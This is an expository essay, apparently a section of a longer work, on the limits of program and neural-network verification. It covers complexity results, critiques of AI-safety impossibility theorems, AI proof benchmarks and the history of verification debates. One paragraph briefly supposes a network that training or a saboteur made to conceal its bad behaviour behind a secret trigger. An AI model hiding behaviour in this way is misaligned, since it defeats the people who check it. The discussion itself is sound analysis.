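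The time model checking takes also depends on the length of the specification. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the result that model checking is PSPACE-complete for linear temporal logic, a common language for specifying runs. It is therefore as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The known methods take time exponential only in the length of the specification, which is usually short, and for a fixed specification the time grows in proportion to the number of states.

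### Verifying neural networks

Each unit in a ReLU neural network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Verifiers typically ask whether any input in a certain range leads to a forbidden output, for example whether a slight change to a picture of a stop sign can make the network mislabel it. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. An input that leads to a forbidden output is easy to confirm once found, but a method that quickly found one whenever one existed would also solve every SAT problem quickly.

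The reason is that a ReLU network can represent a logical formula. Let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. The clause "x or not y or z" becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (x + (1 − y) + z)),

which is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true, and 0 if none is. Add up these expressions for all m clauses of the formula. Then, to penalise values such as ½, subtract

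x − max(0, 2x − 1)

for every variable x. This quantity is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The total can reach m only if some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. So proving that the network's output always stays below m amounts to proving that the formula has no solution.

This construction shows that some networks are hard to verify, and practical tools are designed to work well on the others. They calculate upper and lower limits for each unit's output, and if the limits are too loose, they split the problem into cases. For example, suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and two units output max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Each output is at most 1, so a simple calculation limits their sum to 2. If the tool treats positive and negative x separately, one unit outputs 0 in each case, and the limit falls to 1, the true maximum. With k units that need to be split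 this way, the tool may have to consider 2ᵏ cases.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that tools of this kind again performed best. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 18 questions about the competition's largest network, VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But the two best tools each settled only 152 of 180 questions about a set of networks with 575,000 or 1.1 million parameters, so size is a poor guide to difficulty. Each question about VGGNet16 concerned changes to a particular image, affecting anything from one pixel to all of them, so a positive answer does not show that the network classifies other images correctly.

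Frontier models are much larger. Their developers rarely publish exact sizes, but OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGGNet16. Even small language models are difficult to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of individual attention layers in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, fewer than VGGNet16. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They worked on GPT-2 one layer at a time, proving limits on how far a simpler network used to interpret the layer can deviate from it when synonyms replace words in the input. Such proofs can be combined only if each one covers every input that the preceding block of layers can produce. For layer 6, the range covered was about five times too small.

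Language models also accept an enormous number of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) repeats Dijkstra's point about black boxes for language models: a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every prompt. The paper therefore recommends restricting verification to sets of inputs whose structure a proof can use.

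### From general theorems to particular AI systems

Several authors have used these limits to argue that nobody can verify the safety of advanced AI. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes a typical result by Agarwal (2026), that deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. Like Rice's theorem, this result concerns whole classes of systems and leaves open whether a particular system is easy to verify. Other papers draw conclusions that go further than their theorems.

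Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, relies on a measure of information. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is low for a million zeros and almost always high for a million random digits. In Hasan's paper, from April 2026, x records one input to an AI system, the system's output, and the policy that the output should obey. P(x) means that the output complies. Hasan assumes that a theory T proves only true statements, that a program can list its proofs, and that for infinitely many lengths a substantial fraction of all texts comply. The theorem is that for all sufficiently large n, T cannot prove any statement of the form

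P(x) and K(x) > n.

This is correct, because if T could prove such a statement, a program could search T's proofs for one and print the x it mentions. The program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, so for large n it is shorter than n digits, which contradicts K(x) > n. But the argument does not use P(x), and Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a theory cannot prove high complexity.

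Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant outputs above a certain Kolmogorov complexity. This doesn't follow, because a verifier can prove that an output complies without proving anything about its complexity. Suppose the policy requires only that the output start with a zero. Half of all possible outputs comply, including extremely complex ones, and checking the first digit proves it for each of them. More generally, if a program can check whether an output complies, the record of its run on a compliant output is a proof of compliance. The theorem therefore doesn't show that even one compliant output is impossible to certify.

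*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents several impossibility theorems. It assumes that an AI architecture can implement any yes-or-no function on a large finite set of inputs, and that a system counts as safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any input. It also assumes that more error never means less risk, and that society tolerates less risk from more capable systems. One theorem is that checking perfect safety is coNP-complete. This is the counterpart of the result for ReLU networks, but it concerns whether there is no bad input rather than whether there is one. Again, this holds for the class as a whole, and some members, such as a network that refuses every request, may be very easy to verify.

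Yao acknowledges that worst-case results may matter little in practice, but replies that capable systems will seek out the rare cases in which safety fails. However, the worst case in the theorem is the network that is hardest to check, not the most dangerous input. Any proof that a network is safe already covers its most dangerous input, and a developer may be able to choose a network that is easier to check. Yao's reply is stronger if training, or a saboteur, produces a network that conceals its bad behaviour, like the keypad with a secret code.

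Another of Yao's theorems is that safe ReLU networks have measure zero among all possible parameter settings, so a random choice would almost certainly never find one. The argument is that a tiny change to the parameters can always make a safe network unsafe. A counterexample is a network that computes max(0, wx + b) for x between 0 and 1, where any output above 1 is dangerous. Every choice of w and b between −½ and ½ is safe, and these choices fill a square of area 1. Yao's own experiment also fits the theorem badly. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the 1% threshold, although this is a weaker standard of safety than the theorem's.

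Yao adds that if only one behaviour is safe, it makes up a vanishing fraction of all possible behaviours. The same is true of multiplication. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ functions that turn two 8-bit numbers into a 16-bit number multiplies them, but engineers routinely build circuits for it because they do not choose circuits at random.

Gumbau Mezquita treats a general AI as an arbitrary program that can rewrite itself in arbitrary ways. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can then determine in every case whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can verify a fixed, finite system at a given moment, but concludes that the guarantee can last only if the system stops changing its behaviour. A designer can avoid this conclusion by limiting the rewrites. Suppose the bank's software may rewrite everything except its withdrawal operation, which pays out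 only if there is enough money in the account, and no other part of the software can change the balance. Then the balance never falls below zero, however the rest of the software is rewritten. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. The disagreement is therefore about how much freedom a useful AI system needs, which Rice's theorem cannot settle.

The axioms of arithmetic have infinitely many different models, which are structures in which the axioms hold. Some of these models contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Symons and Horner argue that verifying a program that does arithmetic, as nearly all software does, would require a separate check for each model and would therefore take forever. But a single proof from the axioms holds in every model, just as one invariant covers all values of a and b.

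### How far AI has reduced the cost of proof

An AI system is an algorithm, so it cannot solve the halting problem. But it can take over some of the human work of finding invariants and writing proofs. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who wrote it, because a proof checker can examine every step.

In early tests, language models were much better at writing code than at proving it correct. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 (2025) wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks in the VERINA collection but completed only 4.9% of the proofs in Lean. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for both a program and a proof. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus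 leave much of the proof to automatic solvers, whereas a proof in Lean usually has to spell out more of the steps. For tasks that required only the proof, the success rate in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

*AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) shows how quickly results in Lean have improved since then. Li and Wang translated 159 Rust programs into Lean, wrote a specification for each by hand, and asked AI agents to prove that the programs met their specifications. Most agents could make up to 100 tool calls per program, for example to test a step or look up a theorem. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 3.8% of the programs correct, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0%. The next best model, GPT-6 Sol, proved 18.9%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 27% from 2025, because Li and Wang's agents did not have to write the programs and had more chances to correct their mistakes.

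Opus 5.5 wrote successful proofs for 89.2% of the 93 shorter programs but only half of the 66 longer ones. The largest tenth of the theorems in these proofs accounted for almost half of the proof steps, and these theorems mostly concerned loops, recursion and invariants. Success is much rarer when a model also has to write the specification. The best result that *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) cites for one set of such problems is 5.51%, by GPT-5.5.

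The proofs in Li and Wang's study also do not account for rounding errors. Where a Rust program uses floating-point numbers, which the processor rounds, the Lean version uses exact fractions or real numbers. A proof can therefore show that the algorithm is right even if rounding makes the program give a wrong answer.

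## From the proved program to the running machine

Nobody will read the Lean proofs about 64-bit multipliers from beginning to end. In the 1970s, when hardly any such proofs existed, computer scientists were already arguing about whether to believe them. Some critics thought long program proofs would never earn trust because nobody would read them. A philosopher later objected that even a flawless proof is about a program's text, not the machine the user has to rely on.

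### Proofs without readers

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) begins with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician with a new proof first explains it to colleagues at a blackboard. If they find it plausible, she writes it up and referees read it. Later readers restate the result in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. Mathematicians also find new proofs of old results, and Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity has more than fifty. A theorem that survives this process deserves belief, although almost nobody writes out its formal deduction.

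This scrutiny matters because published proofs are often wrong. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In another case, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. Opinion shifted towards the American result only when a third group reached it by a different proof.

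De Millo and colleagues argue that program proofs cannot go through this process because they are long, shallow and tedious. Nobody explains one at a blackboard or borrows its ideas, so people must believe it blindly or not at all. Programs also change constantly, and a proof of one version may be worthless for another that differs by a single line.

De Millo and colleagues also did not think an automatic verifier would help. They imagined a programmer who feeds in a 300-line program and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". He now knows that the program meets its specification, but not what happens outside its working limits. He may even remove safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language intended for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected proofs to rule them out. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic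 effect, in which a failure is worse the more firmly designers believed that the system could not fail. This warning holds even for a perfect proof. A bank that has proved that its program never lets a balance fall below zero should still check its accounts every night, since a failing disk can change a balance without the program running.

Edsger Dijkstra had already answered the paper's 1977 conference version. In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, he complains that the paper makes program proofs unfit for discussion simply by describing them as long, ugly and boring, while ignoring the scientists who do discuss them. He mocks the suggestion that a line of program needs 66 lines of proof, about the ratio of 20,000 to 300. Mathematicians look for theorems with concise proofs, and Dijkstra expected programmers to do the same. He did not deny that trust has a social side. According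 to egdaylight, Dijkstra wrote in 1961 that one can never guarantee that a proof is correct, and that theorems are plausible partly because so many people have derived them in their own ways.

The magazine Communications of the ACM printed more replies in November 1979, in a set of letters titled *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport compared testing to geometry before Euclid, when people could check a theorem only by drawing diagrams. He considered a program a conjecture unless its correctness had been demonstrated. He was willing to settle for the human standards of mathematicians, and asked the ACM to apply them to the programs it published. The ACM's rules covered indentation and comments but did not require an argument that a program was correct.

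A longer letter gave a counterexample to the claim that nobody rushes off to tell a colleague about a program proof. The writer's colleague could not work out why a certain program for sorting 100 numbers always stops. The program moves along the list, swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order and normally takes a step back after each swap, so its position I goes both up and down. The writer was a mile down the interstate when the answer came, and drove back to deliver it. Let U be the number of pairs in the wrong order, counting all pairs and not just neighbours. Then

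2U − I + 99

falls in every round. If there is no swap, I rises by one. A swap lowers 2U by two, which outweighs the step back. (After a swap at the start of the list, the program moves forward, and the quantity falls by three.) It is at most 9,998 at the beginning and never negative at the start of a round, so the program stops after fewer than 10,000 rounds.

That program has eleven lines, though, and De Millo and colleagues had accepted that small algorithms can have readable proofs. They disputed that such proofs add up to a proof of a billing system. The same letter replies that a program with a main part and n subroutines, each with its own specification, needs n + 1 proofs. A change inside one subroutine leaves the other proofs intact as long as that subroutine's specification stays the same. Similarly, a new monthly fee adds a case to the proof about the bank balance but does not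 affect the cases for deposits and withdrawals. This answers the objection for systems built from well-separated parts. It helps less with systems that have grown through years of patches, which De Millo and colleagues thought typical.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to trust

The long letter also compared verifiers to compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into instructions for a processor. People don't usually read a compiler's output either, but they trust the compiler. Proof assistants such as Lean have since made something similar possible for proofs. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, reread the 1979 paper forty years later and judged its description of how mathematical proofs differ from program proofs pretty accurate. He added that Lamport had later made a similar observation but had not concluded that verification was hopeless.

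Mechanical checking ensures that a proof is valid only if the checker works, as the computer scientist Ilya Sergey notes in his slides. Like Lean, the proof assistant HOL has a small kernel, and a theorem in HOL is a kind of data that only the kernel can create. The programs that search for proofs may be large and full of mistakes. If the kernel is correct, those mistakes can make the search fail or produce a different theorem from the one the user wanted, but they cannot produce a false theorem. A kernel also gets some of the social scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs would lack, because experts can read it and everyone who uses the proof assistant tests it.

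In another of the 1979 letters, Harvey Abramson asked whether anyone would believe a verifier that had verified itself. Self-verification is weak evidence, because a verifier that accepts false proofs might accept a false proof about itself. A second, independently written checker is more convincing, because a false theorem then gets through only if both checkers have errors that let it pass.

Even a perfect proof checker can't verify that a theorem means what its user thinks it means. Suppose a programmer describes the original, faulty cash machines in Lean and declares the balance to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean defines subtraction on natural numbers so that 0 − 1 is 0, which makes "the balance is never below zero" a theorem with a one-step proof. Yet machines A and B have each paid out a dollar from an account that held only one. The proof is correct, but the programmer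 made a mistake in defining the balance as a natural number, and someone who reads only the theorem will miss it.

People therefore still have to read the theorem and all the definitions it depends on. These are usually much shorter than the proof, but they can be long. De Millo and colleagues mentioned that the French national railway's payroll involved more than 3,000 rates of pay, and that the specifications of compilers and operating systems fill volumes. They also pointed out that requirements begin as informal wishes, so the step to a formal specification must be informal, and the long letter's writer agreed.

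De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that a proof is valuable as a check only if the program and the specification are independent of each other. When a program fails, programmers often change the specification based on what the program does, and the two may then agree because they share a mistake.

### Fetzer's objection

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the problem was more fundamental, because the whole idea of verifying programs relies on using the word "program" in two senses. It can mean a logical structure, which Fetzer called an algorithm, or something that makes events happen in a machine. In his view, one can prove things about programs only in the first sense. He concluded that a general and completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility".

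Three critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, condensed the argument into three statements, which Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), reproduces. In slightly shorter form, they are:

1. Program verification aims to guarantee a program's performance by mathematical means.
2. This is possible for algorithms, which machines cannot execute, but not for programs, which they can.
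3. There is little to gain and much to lose by pursuing guarantees that nobody can have.

Fetzer accepted this summary, provided that the first statement describes what supporters of verification believe. He believed the second because a computer is a complex physical system, and people can learn how physical systems behave only from experience, which never provides the certainty of a mathematical proof. Suppose an account is empty, but a faulty memory chip changes the stored 0 to 64. The repaired cash machine will then pay out money the account doesn't hold. The proof about the balance contains no error, but it assumes that the machine follows the rules of the programming language, and with the faulty chip it doesn't.

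In March 1989 the magazine printed a letter of protest from ten researchers under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*. One was Susan Gerhart, who had helped prove the theorem about reliable and valid tests. They denied that anyone in the field promised an absolute guarantee, and called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare and Dijkstra had promised one. Peter Denning, the editor in chief, defended his decision to publish and said the article had gone through four rounds of revision.

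Hoare wrote in 1969 that, in principle, one can find out all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" by pure deduction from its text. The logician Jon Barwise quoted the sentence without those four words, and the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out the omission. Barwise answered that the claim is ambiguous even with the words restored, because "environment" may mean the physical computer or a mathematical model of it. If Hoare meant the physical computer, Fetzer is right and the claim is false. If he meant a model, the claim is reasonable, but the deductions are only as useful as the model is accurate.

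In a 2019 message to a mailing list, Ladkin argues against Fetzer's claim that nobody can ever verify an executable program. He points out that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that Fetzer left specifications out. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, including one that runs on real hardware, and the proof takes a single inference. This refutes Fetzer's claim, but only with a specification that rules nothing out. Once a specification rules out something the hardware could physically do, a proof has to assume that the hardware will not do it, and Fetzer can still ask how anyone knows this.

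In 2025 Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who works on proof assistants, replied in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that physicists also prove theorems about mathematical models and use them to predict how planets move. By Fetzer's reasoning, E = mc² should have no bearing on the real world either. Bevier, Smith and Young had similarly argued that if nobody may reason from a mathematical description of a single logic gate to the gate itself, there can be no physics.

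Paulson accepts that no model can be shown to be right, which is close to what Fetzer called inconclusive or "relative" verification. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing altogether. By 1990 little disagreement remained. In an online exchange, Fetzer and Martin (1990) discuss a list in which Fetzer contrasts the view that proofs guarantee how a program will perform with the view that they provide inconclusive evidence about it. Charlie Martin found that he could disagree with "effectively none" of Fetzer's summary of the debate. Fetzer also insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

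Fetzer's distinction is sound, but it does not support the third statement. A proof that removes every error from the text of a program is a large gain, even if a chip may still fail. Testing cannot guarantee future behavior either, because a machine that works on Monday may break on Tuesday. Tests are even less reliable for software, as Paulson explains, because small differences between cases can have large effects. An experienced motorist can guess from a test drive how a car will handle a steep hill, but a car that resembled software might drive well and then explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

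### How much of a chip did the proof cover?

In his reply to the ten researchers, Fetzer cited a forthcoming paper by Avra Cohn of Cambridge University as a sign that some people in the field understood the issues, but Cohn had rejected his analysis. Her warning was narrower and more useful to engineers. It concerned Viper, a microprocessor that researchers at the British Ministry of Defence had designed for uses such as civil aviation and the control of nuclear power plants. Companies were selling Viper chips as verified. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), Cohn explained what she had and had not proved.

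The designers had described Viper at several levels of detail. The plan was to show that each description correctly implements a more abstract one.

| Level | What it describes | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Top | the effect of each instruction on the memory and the visible registers | the standard for the other levels |
| Major state | the series of events that carries out each instruction | complete |
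| Block | units such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, with the signals between them | behaviour derived, but not compared with the top level |
| Gates | the circuit itself | not attempted |

The completed proof does not cover everything the chip does. The top and major-state descriptions use the same formal expression for the arithmetic unit, and the proof never evaluates it, so the proof would have gone through even if that expression had made 2 + 2 equal 5. The top level also omits what happens when an operator resets the chip or when the memory fails to respond in time, so the proof cannot show that the chip handles either event properly.

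The work revealed minor errors in the top-level specification and in the major-state model. The finished chips did not have these errors, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. This was lucky, but it also shows that the models were only loosely connected to the chips, which could therefore have had errors that the models did not.

At the block level, the designers' description consisted partly of diagrams. When Cohn translated these into logic, she swapped the names of two signal lines, and she derived plausible results from the faulty version before noticing. No proof could have detected the mistake, because the diagram had no exact meaning to compare the translation with.

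Cohn recommended always stating the level of verification, as in "verified at the major state level". In a formal theorem, every assumption appears as a condition, for example that nobody resets the chip in the middle of an instruction. Advertisements and informal summaries tend to leave such conditions out.

### Where testers found the bugs

For years there was little evidence to settle these disputes. In 1979 De Millo and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet verified a single working system. Hoare partly retreated in 1995, when, according to a later account in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that the world did not suffer much from the problems his research had set out to solve. De Millo and Lipton have not changed their minds. Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) reports that they and the moderator all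 agreed with each other at an online "debate" about their paper that year. By then, however, testers had large verified systems to attack.

CompCert is a compiler for the language C. Its central theorem is that the compiled program behaves as the source program prescribes. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, using the compilers to check one another. They found errors in the optimisation stages of the other compilers but none in CompCert's corresponding stages, which the proof covers.

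They did find errors elsewhere in CompCert. Some were in the unverified part that prepares a program for the verified stages. Another involved a PowerPC processor instruction that can hold only numbers up to a certain size. CompCert's formal description of the processor left out this limit, on the assumption that the next tool in the chain would reject numbers that were too large. The proof was valid for the processor as described, so the fault lay in this assumption about a tool outside the compiler.

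Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2017, after examining verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered, but they found bugs that crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most of these arose where verified code met unverified code and an assumption of the proof was false. A few lay in the specifications, and others in the verification tools, so philosophers' distrust of checkers has a practical basis.

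The developers of seL4, a verified operating system kernel, plan for such gaps. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls access to the processor and the memory. The original proof, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues published in 2009, relates the kernel's C code to a formal specification and assumes that the compiler, the hardware and some passages written directly in processor instructions are correct. When Paulson asked Klein what his team still tested, Klein listed:

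- code in the kernel that the proof assumes to be correct
- configurations of the kernel that the proof does not cover
- whether the interface of the verified code is what its designers intended
- speed and other matters of timing
- how the kernel works together with other software.

Testing the interface is a form of validation.

Paulson concludes that people do not seem to find bugs in verified code. Tests cannot show that there are none, but when the same testers ran the same random programs through all parts of the CompCert compiler, they found errors only in parts the proof did not cover. That would be unlikely if the proof had achieved nothing, and it is hard to reconcile with the prediction by De Millo and colleagues that proofs nobody reads could not increase anyone's confidence. They were more convincing about the word "VERIFIED", because a user depends on the whole system, and a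 server that crashes is useless even if the fault is in its unverified part.

Barwise expected the worst gaps to be between a system and the people who use it. Engineers have good reason to trust the mathematical description of a computer because they build the computer to match it, but they don't build the users. Barwise wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs, wishes and abilities. For example, a customer might ask a cash machine for twenty dollars, take a phone call and walk away without the money. The machine pulls the notes back in after half a minute. Her balance stays above zero, and the proof still holds, whether or not the bank returns the twenty dollars to her account.

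## Whether systems that never stop interacting can be proved correct

The bank's proof about the balance covers every sequence of messages that people and machines could send, so it holds even though the bank cannot predict which customers will walk away from their money. Yet in 1997 Peter Wegner, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued that proving interactive systems correct is generally impossible, because they receive endless input from a world that nobody controls. Judging his argument requires knowing how such proofs work and what assumptions they depend on.

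### Always and eventually

In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic as a language for stating requirements on programs. It adds operators about time to ordinary logic, and the bank needs only two of them. For a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on,

- "always P" is true at moment i if P is true at moment i and at every later moment
- "eventually P" is true at moment i if P is true at moment i or at some later moment.

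A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at moment 0. Logicians write □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", and combine the two:

| Formula | When P is true | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always P | at every moment | safety | the balance is zero or more |
| eventually P | at least once | guarantee | the machine finishes starting up |
| always eventually P | infinitely often | recurrence | the telephone line is working |
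| eventually always P | from some moment on | persistence | the new software is in use |

The class names come from Manna and Pnueli, who suggest using the classes as a checklist. For each class, someone writing a specification can ask whether the system needs a property of that kind and whether the specification already includes it.

The bank's first two requirements become

always (balance ≥ 0)

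always (if a request arrives, then eventually the bank answers it).

### The balance, whatever the machines send

Let b be the balance in dollars. The bank's program handles one message at a time, as follows:

| Message | Effect |
|---|---|
| deposit k dollars, where k > 0 | b rises by k |
| withdraw a dollar | if b ≥ 1, b falls by 1; otherwise the bank refuses |
| anything else | b stays the same |

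As in the earlier proof about the repaired cash machines, b ≥ 0 holds before the first message and every row of the table preserves it, so by induction it holds after any number of messages.

The proof does not depend on how the cash machines behave. A thief could replace one with a laptop that constantly sends random messages, and the balance would still never fall below zero. False deposits would lose the bank money without taking the balance below zero, so the bank needs another requirement to prevent that loss. The proof does assume that the bank's own computer follows the table and that no other program changes b.

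Often the required property is true but too weak for the induction to work. Suppose the bank lets a machine reserve a dollar while it counts the notes, and collect the dollar afterwards. Let h be the number of reserved dollars. A machine can reserve a dollar only if b − h is at least 1, which raises h by 1. It can collect a dollar only if h is at least 1, which lowers both b and h by 1. If the prover knows only that b ≥ 0, the case b = 0 and h = 1 causes trouble, because collecting the dollar would make the balance negative. The system never gets into that state, but the condition b ≥ 0 does not exclude it. The solution is to prove the stronger condition

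0 ≤ h ≤ b.

A deposit preserves this because it only raises b. Reserving a dollar preserves it because h + 1 is at most b beforehand, and collecting a reserved dollar preserves it because that lowers both h and b by 1. Finding such a condition is often the hard part of the proof, as it is with loop invariants.

### Why answers require fairness

The second requirement is harder to prove without knowing how the bank chooses between requests. Suppose it has no queue and may pick any waiting request. Machine A sends a request, then machine B sends one, and the bank answers B. B sends another, and the bank answers B again. If this goes on forever, A never gets an answer. The program allows every step of this run, so it does not meet the requirement.

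To exclude such runs, a proof can use a fairness assumption. There are two common kinds, called weak and strong fairness:

weak: if an action is eventually always possible, the system performs it infinitely often

strong: if an action is infinitely often possible, the system performs it infinitely often.

Weak fairness is enough for machine A as long as the line works. The bank can answer A's waiting request at any moment, so under weak fairness it must eventually do so. If the line keeps failing and recovering, the bank's ability to answer is repeatedly interrupted, and weak fairness no longer guarantees an answer. Strong fairness still guarantees one, because the line recovers infinitely often. If the line fails permanently, neither assumption gets A an answer.

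Engineers can sometimes replace a fairness assumption with a better design. With a first-come, first-served queue, they can prove that the bank will not pass over A forever. If the bank instead tosses a fair coin whenever both machines are waiting, the probability that it passes over A n times in a row is 1/2ⁿ, so the probability of passing over A forever is zero. The bank has to rely on experience for the telephone line, but no finite record can prove or refute that the line always recovers, because a working line might fail for good tomorrow, and a line that is down today might recover next week.

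### Model checking and the search for a loop

When a system has finitely many states, a model checker can look for runs like the one in which A waits forever. To refute "always P", it looks for a path from the initial state to a state in which P is false. To refute a requirement that something eventually happens, it has to find an infinite run, which it can do by finding a loop. If A waits forever in some run, that run must visit some state twice while A is waiting, because there are only finitely many states. The system can then repeat the steps between the two visits forever.

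In the example, each machine is either idle or waiting, so there are four states. The model checker reports this run:

| Step | Event | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sends a request | waiting | idle |
| 2 | B sends a request | waiting | waiting |
| 3 | the bank answers B | waiting | idle |

The state after step 3 is the same as after step 1, so steps 2 and 3 can repeat forever. If the user adds weak fairness for answers to A, the model checker ignores every loop in which the bank could answer A at every step but never does. No violation remains, so the requirement holds.

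The same method works for more complicated formulas. The model checker translates the negation of the formula into a small automaton that tracks what has happened so far, then searches the combined states of the system and the automaton for a suitable loop.

The model of the bank makes no assumptions about what customers will do, so an idle machine may send a request at any time or never send one. The customers' choices can therefore produce infinitely many different runs, but the model checker has only four states to examine. For larger systems, state explosion is again the obstacle.

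### Proving one part at a time

In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove that each part of a system behaves well if its surroundings meet certain conditions, and then check that the other parts meet those conditions. Suppose the bank wants to be sure that the machines never pay out more than it has subtracted from accounts. The team that builds the machines proves that they pay out at most one dollar for each approval they receive. The team at the bank proves that its program subtracts a dollar before it sends each approval. If the network never duplicates or invents an approval, then at every moment

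dollars paid ≤ approvals received ≤ approvals sent ≤ dollars subtracted.

If the network delivers the same approval twice, the middle inequality can fail, and a machine may pay out two dollars when the bank subtracted only one. The engineers can remove that part of the assumption by giving each approval its own number and making the machines ignore numbers they have already received. They must still assume that nobody forges an approval with a new number.

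Reasoning about two parts can seem circular when each depends on the other. Suppose each of two machines shows an "out of service" sign only if the other was showing it one step earlier, and at first neither does. By induction over the steps, neither machine ever shows the sign. This works because each step relies only on earlier ones. The same argument fails for liveness, the property that something eventually happens. Even if each machine will eventually show the sign once the other does, it does not follow that either ever will, because both may wait forever.

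### Wegner's argument

Wegner compared interactive systems with algorithms that receive all their input at the start. He called his model of an interactive system an interaction machine. His argument about correctness has four steps:

1. An interactive system receives input while it runs, from an environment it does not control. However much input anyone has described, the environment can always add to it.
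2. The possible inputs are therefore infinite streams, and nobody can list all of these, even in an infinitely long list.
3. A logic is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it proves everything that is true. A program can list the theorems of a sound and complete logic one by one. Since nobody can list the behaviour of an interactive system, no logic of this kind can describe it completely.
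4. Proving an interactive system correct is therefore impossible, and not just difficult.

The second step uses a standard argument of Georg Cantor's to show that no list can contain every endless stream of coins and pushes for a turnstile. Given any such list, we can construct a new stream whose first event differs from the first event of stream 1, whose second event differs from the second event of stream 2, and so on. The new stream differs from every stream on the list, so the list is incomplete. Mathematicians call a collection that cannot be completely listed uncountable.

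Wegner distinguished two types of correctness. Type 1 means that correct behaviour exists, which he thought was provable in many cases. Type 2 means that incorrect behaviour does not exist, which he thought was generally unprovable. He accepted that programs can still be proved correct under carefully qualified conditions, but also recommended checking results while the system runs. His 1995 tutorial notes, *Models and Paradigms of Interaction*, had already described the complete behaviour of interactive systems as "inherently unspecifiable".

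Goldin and Wegner (2002), in *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation*, restate the third step in terms of observations. Each distinct possible observation of a system corresponds to a property of it. An interactive system allows uncountably many observations, so it has uncountably many properties. A logic has only countably many theorems, so some of these properties have no proof.

### One proof for all the streams

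The first two steps are correct, but the conclusion does not follow from them. A proof doesn't have to examine the streams one at a time. The induction about the balance covers every infinite stream of messages, even though there are uncountably many. Similarly, proving that the square of a real number is never negative doesn't require a list of the real numbers. The theorem about the balance is also of type 2, since it rules out every run in which the balance is negative.

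Wegner's simplest example shows the same thing. His "interactive identity machine" repeatedly reads a message and sends it back, forever. He believed its behaviour is richer than any algorithm's because it can pass on whatever intelligence its environment provides, but it is easy to prove that it echoes correctly. Before the first round, the records of messages received and messages sent are both empty. Each round adds the same message to both records, so they are identical after n rounds. This holds for every n and every input stream, so the machine never sends back anything it did not receive.

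Wegner illustrated the power of echoing with a person who knows nothing about chess but plays two masters at once, copying each master's moves on the other board. He expected this person to win half the games. The two games are identical, with the person on opposite sides, so they end in either a win and a loss or two draws. Ignoring the clocks, the person therefore provably scores exactly one point out of two if the games finish, however well or badly the masters play. Nobody can prove that the person's moves will be good without assuming that the masters' moves are good.

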